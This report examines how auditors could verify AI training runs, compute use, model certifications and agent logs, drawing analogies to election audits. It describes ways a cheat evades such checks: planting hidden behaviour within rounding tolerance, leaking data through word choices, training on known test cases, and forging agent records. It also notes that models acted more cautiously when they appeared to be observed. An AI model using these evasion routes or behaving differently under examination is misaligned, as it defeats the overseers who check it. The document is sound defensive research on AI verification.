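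As with a model's answers, honest replays rarely match exactly because of rounding. The auditor has to allow for some difference, and a cheat can make changes that stay within that allowance. Proof-of-learning combines the differences in all the weights into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. If rounding shifts each of a million weights by 0.001, the distance is 1. A cheat who changes only one weight, by 1, produces the same distance.

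The problem gets worse as segments get longer, because rounding differences build up. Su and colleagues tried to plant false answers in a language model with 4 billion weights while staying within the allowed distance. They never succeeded when the auditor replayed single steps, but always did when each segment had 2,000 steps.

### Blocks and intervals

A customer who pays for training may not be allowed to see the model's weights. The replay then has to run on the provider's premises in a trusted execution environment, which is usually too small to hold a large model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this with AFTUNE, a system that divides a run into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model for eight steps. The provider hashes the values that cross the edges of each block and sends the hashes to the customer. After training,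 the customer picks blocks to check, and a program in the trusted environment compares the stored values with the hashes and repeats the computation. Neighbouring blocks share the values at their common edge, which links the separate checks.

As with challenged ballots, the chance of detection depends on how many blocks are false and what share of them the customer checks. Jin and colleagues calculate what this means for a short run on a model with 8 billion weights:

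| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the training examples | 10%, only where data enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50% |

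The last row is the most worrying because a provider may be able to plant a hidden behaviour by tampering with just one block, and the customer can only be sure of catching this by checking every block.

AFTUNE increased training time by 11% to 28% for a model with 14 billion weights, and by 18% to 36% for a smaller one. Checking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. The stored values took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for only 2,048 training examples, so storage could become a serious obstacle in a long run. The method also fails if someone breaks into the trusted execution environment.

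Su and colleagues' system, OVIG, needs much less storage because it keeps checkpoints only at the ends of long intervals. The provider publishes its commitments on a blockchain, and a random value that appears later determines which intervals to check. A committee repeats those intervals on its own chips and compares gradients instead of weights. It looks at the whole range of differences, so a big change in a few places stands out. The allowed differences are three times the limits found in honest runs on ten types of chip.

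In the intervals it checked, OVIG caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried, including one in which the provider skipped a tenth of each batch of data. Checking 5% of the intervals would add an estimated 14.3% to the computing for a run of a million steps that adjusts only 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights.

A million steps make 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a 5% check covers 25 of them. A provider who cheats in 50 intervals has about a 93% chance of being caught, but one who cheats in a single interval has only a 5% chance. OVIG therefore requires a deposit, which the provider loses if a check fails. In the example, the deposit is about $493 if the committee checks 5% of the intervals and $2,436 if it checks 1%. This should deter a contractor who wants to save money, but no deposit would be large enough to deter a government that expects a military advantage. OVIG also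 requires an honest majority on the committee, and its members see the training data they check.

Both systems are designed for a customer who supplies the data and the recipe. In an audit of an AI developer, the developer writes the recipe, so a replay shows only that the developer followed its own recipe. Someone still has to read the committed code and examine the data to decide whether the recipe was acceptable.

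### Proving a run mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip or a committee, but a proof of training has to cover the gradients and weight updates as well as the model's answers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also known as VeriLoRA, for a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. For one training step on one example, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

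Proving one step for the slowest model therefore took about 13 minutes, and proving 10,000 steps one after another would take three months. Training a frontier model from scratch is far more demanding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing proof methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by proving what a model can do instead of how it was trained. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot train the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by adding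 up separate measurements of each type of operation on artificial inputs.

A score can hint at what the training data contained, because a model that predicts a particular document unusually well may have memorised it. But different data or ten times as much computing could produce the same score, so this kind of proof cannot enforce a limit on the size of a run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, argue that proofs of a full frontier run are possible if the developer proves only small random samples of it. Their design has four parts:

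1. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model.
2. At every step, it also commits to six sets of intermediate values in each layer.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the messages between the machines in the cluster.
4. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen values match both the commitments and the messages.

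The third part matters because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Most of the extra cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results. The measurements behind that figure come from a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips, while the run they have in mind used 16,384 chips. The estimate also leaves out the cost of producing the proofs.

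The design does not yet cover runs spread over several data centres, training by reward, or models that use only some of their weights for each word. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important at the frontier, and they list 13 open problems. Nobody has built the design, so the "is possible" in the title is a prediction.

### Counting chips as officials count ballots

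All of these methods start with a run the developer has declared. To detect undeclared runs, an auditor needs something like the ballot count in a compliance audit, which would show whether any ballots were missing.

The equivalent for a data centre is *compute accounting*. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can show 5 million chip-hours of declared training, 1.5 million of answering users and 500,000 of idle time and repairs, 200,000 remain unexplained. If those figures are right, a hidden run at that site could have used at most 200,000 chip-hours.

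Inspectors can draw on several measurements, and each has a weakness:

| What inspectors measure | What it could reveal | How a cheat might avoid detection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chips that have left for a secret site | Use chips that were never on the list |
| Chip-hours | Undeclared work at a known site | Claim that declared jobs took longer than they did |
| Power | Chips at work while the log shows them idle | Disguise the hidden job as a declared one |
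| Network traffic | Undeclared data going in or out | Hide data inside ordinary answers |

Chip-hours are harder to count than ballots because the same job can take more or less time depending on how well the software uses the chips. Suppose an operator says that a job used 30% of the chips' capacity when it used 40%. The job needed only three-quarters of the declared time, so the operator can use the other quarter for something else, and the declared hours will still account for all of the chips' time.

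### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend that states don't rely on any single measurement. They propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months:

1. Security features inside the chips keep a record of the work.
2. Devices on the network cables compare the traffic between chips with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run samples of the work to see whether the declared jobs account for the total.
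4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations by their own means.

Baker and colleagues want each of the six layers to be able to verify an agreement on its own, so that a cheat would have to defeat them all. They say a cheat could probably evade the first three for now, and that these need much more research. The last three could start soon because they need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

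The layers are also not fully independent. Both the network devices and the sensors depend on a separate group of computers, which all sides trust, to analyse what they collect. Anyone who compromised those computers could defeat both layers, just as someone who compromised a voting machine that produces both the paper and the electronic record could falsify both.

### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

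Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out one version of the network layer in detail. They would send all of a data centre's outside traffic through a gateway:

1. Inspectors make sure that no other cable or transmitter connects the site to the outside world.
2. The gateway overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and sends packets out on a fixed timetable, because the operator could use either the fields or the timing to send a secret message.
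3. It hashes the contents and gives the inspectors only the hashes. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same hash.

The values that overwrite the spare fields must be random, and neither side trusts the other to choose them. Each side therefore commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Optical splitters in the cables give both sides a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's equipment without trusting its processors.

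If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Even on pessimistic assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives to store a year's data, less than 1% of the site's cost.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, but say their own design still needs testing.

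The gateway also can't stop a hidden run. It can only make the results hard to get out, and it leaves a large gap. An operator can often choose between several words in a language model's answer without arousing suspicion, and can use those choices as a code. Replaying the answers with the same random numbers limits this leak to about 0.1 bits per token. But a site with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second, so it could still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exactly repeatable answers would close most of the gap, but inspectors would need to know the precise hardware, software and grouping of requests behind each answer.

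### Is too little computing left for a hidden run?

Compute accounting aims to show that, after subtracting all verified work, too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this argument "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying what chips are doing. How convincing this argument is depends mainly on the size of the run that inspectors want to rule out.

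If inspectors can account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, those 5,000 could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would take them about 16 years. Accounting for 95% of the work is therefore enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but not one of 10²⁵.

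Even 95% may be optimistic, because an operator can easily overstate the time a job needs. The unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list include estimating a job's fastest possible time and recognising code and data designed to pass a partial replay while doing something else.

The argument also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If better methods each year halved the computing needed for a given ability, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations to train would take an eighth of that after three years, and the hidden run would last two years instead of 16. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller sites and find smaller gaps. A limit on only the first stage of training would also miss later training and heavy computing while a model answers, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says future agreements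 may need to cover.

### Chips that nobody counted

Auditors could fully account for every known site and still miss a secret one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for hidden buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory or in declared data centres, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that they stayed there.

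Future chips could also report their own location. A chip that answers a signal from a server within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away, since light can make a round trip of only 600 kilometres in that time. But if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to sign its answers, another computer near the server can answer in its place. Tracking new chips also doesn't help with chips that people bought or smuggled before the tracking began.

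A country could use distributed training to break an agreement by dividing a run among many sites with, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors couldn't safely ignore sites of that size. One proposal is to let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, the group needs only about one megabyte a second to send out its answers. At that speed, sending a full set of updates for a model with 405 billion weights, about 810 gigabytes, would take more than nine days.

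That is a strong barrier to ordinary training, but not to methods that exchange less data. If a new technique cut the data a thousandfold, each exchange would take less than 14 minutes. The limit on the connection would then have to fall as training methods improved, but it could not fall much if the chips are still to serve users.

Proponents reply that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, such as visits to data centres, and that whistleblowers and interviews could expose a violation at any site. It is reasonable to hope that people would expose a secret project on thousands of chips, since it needs engineers, builders and suppliers, but a state can make this less likely by punishing informers.

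A private auditor checking one company has an easier task than treaty inspectors. The company has to buy or rent its chips and pay for electricity, so its suppliers hold invoices and contracts that it cannot easily rewrite. The auditor can compare these records with the declared runs, much as the mail gateway's records revealed a fourth email missing from the agent's own log.

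## What is lost when the auditor cannot see the computation?

An auditor who cannot see a computation may still get proof that it ran correctly. Her main loss is the ability to judge whether the model behaves acceptably, because nobody has agreed on a formula for that. Deeper access lets her conclude much more, but even full access gives her no equivalent of a hand recount, which can settle an election because everyone accepted the counting rule beforehand.

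### Why a correct calculation can still be a bad one

Elections hide how each person voted but publish the counting rule. In the toy election, the rule was to add the votes. A proof that officials decrypted the right total therefore also proved who won, provided the recorded votes were genuine.

An AI company may hide its model's weights, training data and prompts. The weights, which determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer, are billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide claims, and the model denies Alice's. A zero-knowledge proof can show her that the committed model produced the denial, but the proof would be just as valid if the model denied every claim.

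Before anyone can prove that a model's behaviour meets a requirement, somebody has to write the requirement as a formula. This is easy for accuracy, which is the share of answers that match known correct ones. Fairness is harder because it has several formulas, which can conflict, and a proof can't establish which one a model should satisfy. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires a lender to approve the same share of men and women. Suppose 80 of every 100 male applicants would repay a loan, and 60 of every 100 female applicants. A perfect model that approves exactly those people misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points, even though it approves every man and every woman who would repay.

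Safety has no agreed formula. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. Whether a thief can steal the weights depends on a company's staff and networks, so an auditor could not determine this from any calculation on the weights. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm once someone builds it into an agent.

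### A valid certificate for a bad model

Even a requirement with a clear formula can mislead. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, study cryptographic proofs that a hidden model meets a standard, such as 95% accuracy on an auditor's test cases. Their main example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. If the insurer knows the test cases before it commits to a model, it can cheat like this:

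1. It puts every test case into its training data with the correct answer.
2. It adds near-copies of each case, all labelled "deny". For a 40-year-old's claim of $1,000, these might be the same claim from people aged 39.9 and 40.1, and claims of $999 and $1,001 from the same person. With 1,000 test cases and ten features per case, that makes 20,000 near-copies.
3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, in the ordinary way. The tree learns to approve a claim only if it is almost identical to a test case that deserved approval.
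4. It commits to the tree and proves that the tree is accurate on the test cases.

The proof is valid. Adding a proof of training would not help, because the insurer trained the tree correctly on the data it committed to.

Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public datasets, usually with 1,000 test cases, and gave the near-copies wrong answers instead of always "deny". One model scored over 99% in the audit but less than 30% on new cases from the same source, where guessing at random between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. A similar attack produced models that treated men and women almost equally on the audit data and almost completely unequally elsewhere. Both attacks still worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit data.

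If an auditor asks for proof that the training data resemble the test data, a provider can forge the data by adding more copies of the test cases until the averages match. Data forged this way passed Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were open to the attack as designed. The other three did not specify when the provider sees the test data, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance.

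Luck and colleagues stress that the attack does not break the cryptography. Their mathematical proof that it works covers decision trees, and they have only preliminary results for neural networks, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about language models. The weakness is familiar, though, because any developer who knows the test questions can train a model on them.

### Drawing the questions after the model is fixed

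The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random from the kind of cases the model will face. The provider then proves the model's accuracy on those test cases. One of the three schemes that resisted the attack already works in this order, and the other two check the answers given to real customers.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the limit is 5% errors and she draws 10,000 cases. To allow for random variation, she passes any model that gets up to 7% of them wrong. A model that meets the limit will then almost always pass, and one with a true error rate above 9% will pass less than once in 1,000 audits. In general, the probability of wrongly failing the first model, or of wrongly passing the second, is at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²), where *n* is the number of cases and δ is the allowance, here 0.02.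 Halving the allowance while keeping the same bound requires 40,000 cases.

For the same reason, officials in a risk-limiting audit publish the ballot records before anyone rolls the dice to choose the sample. The guarantee is weaker for AI because test cases stand in for questions that customers have not asked yet, whereas election auditors sample from the ballots that decided the election. If next year's claims differ from the test cases, the result may no longer hold.

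The draw is also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can repeat the draw in an election audit, but they have to trust the AI auditor to choose her cases fairly. She could reduce this problem by committing to a large pool of cases beforehand and rolling public dice to choose among them. She also needs new cases for every audit, because a provider that has seen the old ones can train its next model on them. As alternatives, Luck and colleagues mention keeping the test data encrypted even during the audit or checking the model continuously on real use.

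Random tests can easily miss rare failures, just as a random sample of Anthropic's test runs would probably have missed the intrusions. A model may also behave differently when it seems to be under examination. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Sampling real conversations would avoid this problem, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such sampling does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

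The remedy does not apply to requirements that involve no test data. One example is *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person. The noise is only enough to hide a single copy of a person's record, so a provider can defeat the protection by putting the same record into the training data many times, and the proof of training will still be valid. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would expose the duplicates, but they have not worked out an efficient scheme.

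### What each depth of access lets an auditor conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The higher levels give auditors more access and leave fewer ways for a company to mislead them.

| Level | Time and access | Conclusion it could support | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new cyberattacks" | Undisclosed systems, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
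| 2 | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years; every model, the training data and all relevant staff | There was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment or hardware, collusion between several parties |
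| 4 | Continuous; adds tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The first two levels can detect mistakes but are unlikely to detect fraud. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level and $1 million or more for the second. The third and fourth could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

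Companies have tried audits of widely different depths, many of them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early pilot in which reviewers read both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Even a review of a company's argument can be useful. In May 2026, METR concluded that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

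A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find weak reasoning in it but cannot find what it omits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

The company then gave a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was worded less confidently, with a best estimate just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Nobody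 could have learned this from the public version, even by checking its fingerprint.

OpenAI's pilot is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements the company signed with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

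### A few trusted auditors, or proofs for everyone?

The main argument for letting a few vetted people see everything is that they can follow up on things nobody thought to specify. A proof establishes only what its formula states, while an auditor working on site can ask an engineer why a test disappeared and then ask to see the test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people matters most, since auditors can get nothing done with a million documents.

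Auditors inside a company can also examine a model while it is being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Confidential access also protects secrets that publication would expose.

But everyone else then has to trust the auditors. Chiodo worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it hard to criticise the company, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies still either produce the safety tests themselves or choose who produces them. Brundage and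 colleagues would require waiting periods before people move between companies and audit firms, and a non-profit body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors. At the third level, they would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

The public may also see an auditor's conclusions without the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers cannot test the reasoning.

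Proofs that anyone can check avoid this problem. A company's harshest critic gets the same evidence as its closest partner, and the result does not depend on an auditor's relationship with the staff. This matters most between parties who would never accept each other's auditors, such as rival states. For a question with an agreed formula, such as which model gave an answer, a public proof is preferable if the company can afford to produce it. There is no agreed formula for determining whether training encouraged a model to deceive people, and for now only people with deep access can investigate that properly.

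### Nothing to recount

When officials recount an election by hand, they only have to read the voters' marks on the paper ballots correctly, because everyone agreed in advance that those marks decide the winner.

Suppose an auditor replays the model's decision on Alice's claim with the same weights, prompt and random numbers. The replay can confirm that the model denied the claim, but if the denial was a mistake, the replay repeats it. Another model might approve the claim, but that would not make its answer right. An experienced assessor could review the case and a court could overrule the assessor, but each would be making a new judgement. A computer can verify a mathematical proof or run a program's tests, but most questions in a safety audit have no accepted check of this kind.

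In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers had seen the private report and extensive internal data, so lack of access did not cause the disagreement. In the assessment published the same day, METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

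In an election, a lead of one vote is enough to win once everyone accepts the count. But an estimated speed-up of 1.97 doesn't establish whether the true figure is above or below 2, and a second team with the same data might estimate 2.1. A company can restore an old copy of its weights or reverse a decision about a customer, but it cannot learn from any stored record which answer was right. The company and its auditors can at least agree beforehand on what to measure and who decides if the measurement is unclear.

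## Would pairing readable records with commitments give AI logs what neither gives alone?

Pairing readable records with commitments would help settle factual questions, such as whether an agent made a payment, but only if different parties write the records. A published commitment exposes later edits to a transcript, and the transcript supplies the content, which nobody can recover from the commitment's hash. But if one company produces both, it can write a false transcript and commit to that. Records from banks, mail gateways and other third parties can expose the falsehood when an agent acts on the outside world. They help much less with training runs and internal tests.

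### A design for one company

The design below is an illustration. It combines parts that different people have proposed or tested separately.

Suppose an online shop runs an AI agent that answers customers and pays refunds. The agent runs an openly published model on the shop's own servers. The shop promises that a staff member will approve every refund above $200 before the agent pays it. Alice, a customer, asks for a $250 refund.

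1. Before the month starts, the shop publishes the rule, the dates it covers, the records that would settle whether the agent kept to it, and who writes each record. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check a claim about an agent until these things are fixed. The shop also publishes a fingerprint of its model.
2. A logging program that the agent cannot alter records every message to and from the model and every program the agent starts. Dai and colleagues built and tested one. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems of several agents, would also cover messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory and tasks that one agent passes to another. It numbers the entries at each point, so a later deletion leaves a gap.
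3. A *custodian*, a separate organisation with no stake in the agent's behaviour, stores the full transcripts. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, describes such a custodian, which would refuse any record that arrives more than five minutes after capture. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) drafts a common format for agent conversations.
4. Every hour, the custodian publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the new transcripts, and outside witnesses sign it.
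5. Alice gets a signed commitment with the agent's answer and, within the hour, proof that her conversation is under the published root. Guo and colleagues' auditing system also returns a commitment with every answer.
6. The bank signs its own record of the refund. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an agent contacts should do this.
7. After the month's last root is public, observers roll dice to choose which conversations the auditor will read and which answers she will recompute. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking training runs, uses the hash of a blockchain's next block instead, because nobody can know it when they commit.

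The auditor then uses a computer to compare every bank record with the transcripts. She reads the chosen conversations and replays the chosen answers on her own copy of the model.

Some of the borrowed parts need changes. Emirdag's records contain hashes and optional plain-language summaries, not full conversations. The shop would write those summaries itself, so a false summary could sit beside a correct hash, much as a ballot's text can differ from its barcode. The custodian in this design therefore keeps the full text. Figuera encrypts each service's receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, but here the owner is the shop, which is the party under audit. This design would need to encrypt receipts to the auditor as well, an arrangement Figuera suggests for regulators but has not built.

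A separate system should also record the approvals. In the case Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email with an attachment. The company's rule required a permission from a separate server, naming the recipient and the file, and that server had issued none. The confirmation showed only that somebody had clicked a button under the user's account. The shop's staff should therefore approve refunds through a server that the agent does not control, and the server should record the customer and the exact amount. If the bank paid Alice $250 and the server's complete log holds no approval for that refund, the refund alone shows that the shop broke its promise.

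### Do two accounts expose more than one?

Dai and colleagues' experiments provide the best evidence so far. They altered 115 agent records by removing, adding or changing one message in each, and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

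A readable record alone is therefore weak evidence of its own accuracy. Dai and colleagues' separate logging program exposed every falsehood in the 28 falsified runs that a hash chain had passed. Another program compared the two accounts line by line, so nobody had to find discrepancies by reading.

They then tested the comparison, with every rule set in advance, on runs with a model from another company. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 untouched records. In 15 of those records, it also found tool calls that the harness had dropped.

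The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so longer runs may be harder to check. An attacker who knew the rules also exploited a gap by repeating a genuine sentence where it did not belong, and succeeded in all 35 attempts. After a one-line fix, the same attacker failed in all 50 attempts.

Having a second account made the difference here, and that account did not have to be cryptographic. The commitment is meant to stop anyone from quietly altering the accounts afterwards to make them agree.

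### Seven faults

The table compares the shop's transcript, a published commitment to it, and the full design with its custodian, outside records and random checks.

| Fault | Transcript alone | Commitment alone | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a record later | Usually reveals nothing | Detects the edit but cannot restore the text | Detects the edit and restores the text from the custodian's copy |
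| The log omits an action | Reveals nothing unless other text refers to it | Detects a removed entry, but not an action that nobody logged | Detects the omission if the action reached the bank or the logging program, and recovers what they recorded |
| A record is false when written | A reader may notice something odd | Detects nothing | Detects the falsehood if an outside record disagrees, and may correct it |
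| The shop uses a different model | Rarely reveals anything | Detects nothing | Detects frequent substitution by replaying answers; the shop can answer again with the right model |
| The shop loses its transcripts | Cannot restore them | Shows that records existed | Restores them from the custodian's copies |
| Someone loses a decryption key | No effect if the text is not encrypted | Old proofs still work, but encrypted text is unreadable | Restores the text if a readable copy or enough shares of the key survive |
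| The proof software has a flaw | No effect, but also no protection against edits | May accept a forged record | Auditors can still compare transcripts with outside records, and check the hashes again after a repair |

Later edits are probably the easiest of these faults to cause. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. Pairing also handles later edits better than the other faults, because the commitment reveals the edit and the custodian has the original.

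The row on keys depends on how the custodian stores the text. If the only copies are encrypted and one key opens them all, losing that key makes the record permanently unreadable, as happened to the votes in Basel. Figuera's receipts have this weakness, because an owner who loses the private key can never again read earlier receipts.

Even the full design restores only the record of what the agent did. A restored transcript may show that the agent paid the wrong person, but the shop still has to get the money back.

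### How many conversations must the auditor read?

Suppose the month's log holds a million conversations, and the auditor always recognises a false one when she reads it. If 1% are false, 299 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If only one conversation in the million is false, she has to read 950,000 to have the same chance.

| False conversations in one million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at five minutes each |
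|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 100 | About 29,500 | More than a working year |
| 1 | 950,000 | About 40 working years |

The last figure is for a log of exactly a million entries. In a much larger log with the same share of false entries, she would need about three million checks.

Real readers also miss some false records. If the auditor recognises only half of the false conversations she checks, as the more careful AI reader did with altered records, she needs 598 checks instead of 299. At that reader's rate of false alarms, she would also wrongly suspect about 30 genuine records.

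Election auditors can use small samples because it takes many false ballots to produce a wrong winner. At a 4% margin, at least 2% of the ballots would have to be wrong, and VotingWorks, which makes election software, gives a sample size of 170 ballots for a 5% risk limit. A single false ballot is very hard to find this way, but it would not change the winner at that margin.

Election officials can use the reported margin to calculate how large a sample they need. An AI log has no such margin, so an auditor has to decide how rare a fault she needs to find. The shop's agent might handle 999,999 conversations properly and in the other one email the whole customer database to a stranger.

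The best response is to check everything by computer where possible, instead of sampling. Figuera estimates that verifying 100,000 service receipts takes about 32 seconds of processor time, so a million would take less than six minutes. The auditor can therefore match every refund to a transcript and save her reading for questions that need judgement. She should read all the large refunds and every conversation in which the agent contacted an unfamiliar service. She still needs to read a random sample of the other conversations, because the shop may learn which cases she always reads.

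Sampling works better for detecting model substitution, because a company that wants to save money has to use the cheaper model often. Karvonen and colleagues point out that systematic faults show up consistently in randomly chosen outputs. A software bug that affects every answer is even easier to find.

Sampling can also show whether the custodian still has the transcripts. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes how to test this without downloading the files. If 1% of 10,000 blocks of data are missing or damaged, checking 460 at random detects the problem with 99% probability. Smaller losses would usually go undetected, so the method also adds spare data. With eight extra blocks for every 100, any eight of the 108 can be lost and rebuilt from the others. A dishonest custodian who knew which blocks were grouped together could delete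 nine from one group, too many to rebuild, so the grouping has to be secret.

The spare data gives stored files something like an election's margin, since a loss too small to detect is usually small enough to repair. But it protects only what the custodian received, so if the shop sent a false transcript, the spare data would restore that false transcript.

### Can two records share one fault?

The main objection to pairing is that a transcript and its hash are not independent. If the shop's software writes "refund declined" when the agent paid the refund, the hash commits to a false statement. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures and outside checkpoints do not help if the company's own entries are the only evidence. Some designers openly accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder*, for example, lists completeness as a non-goal.

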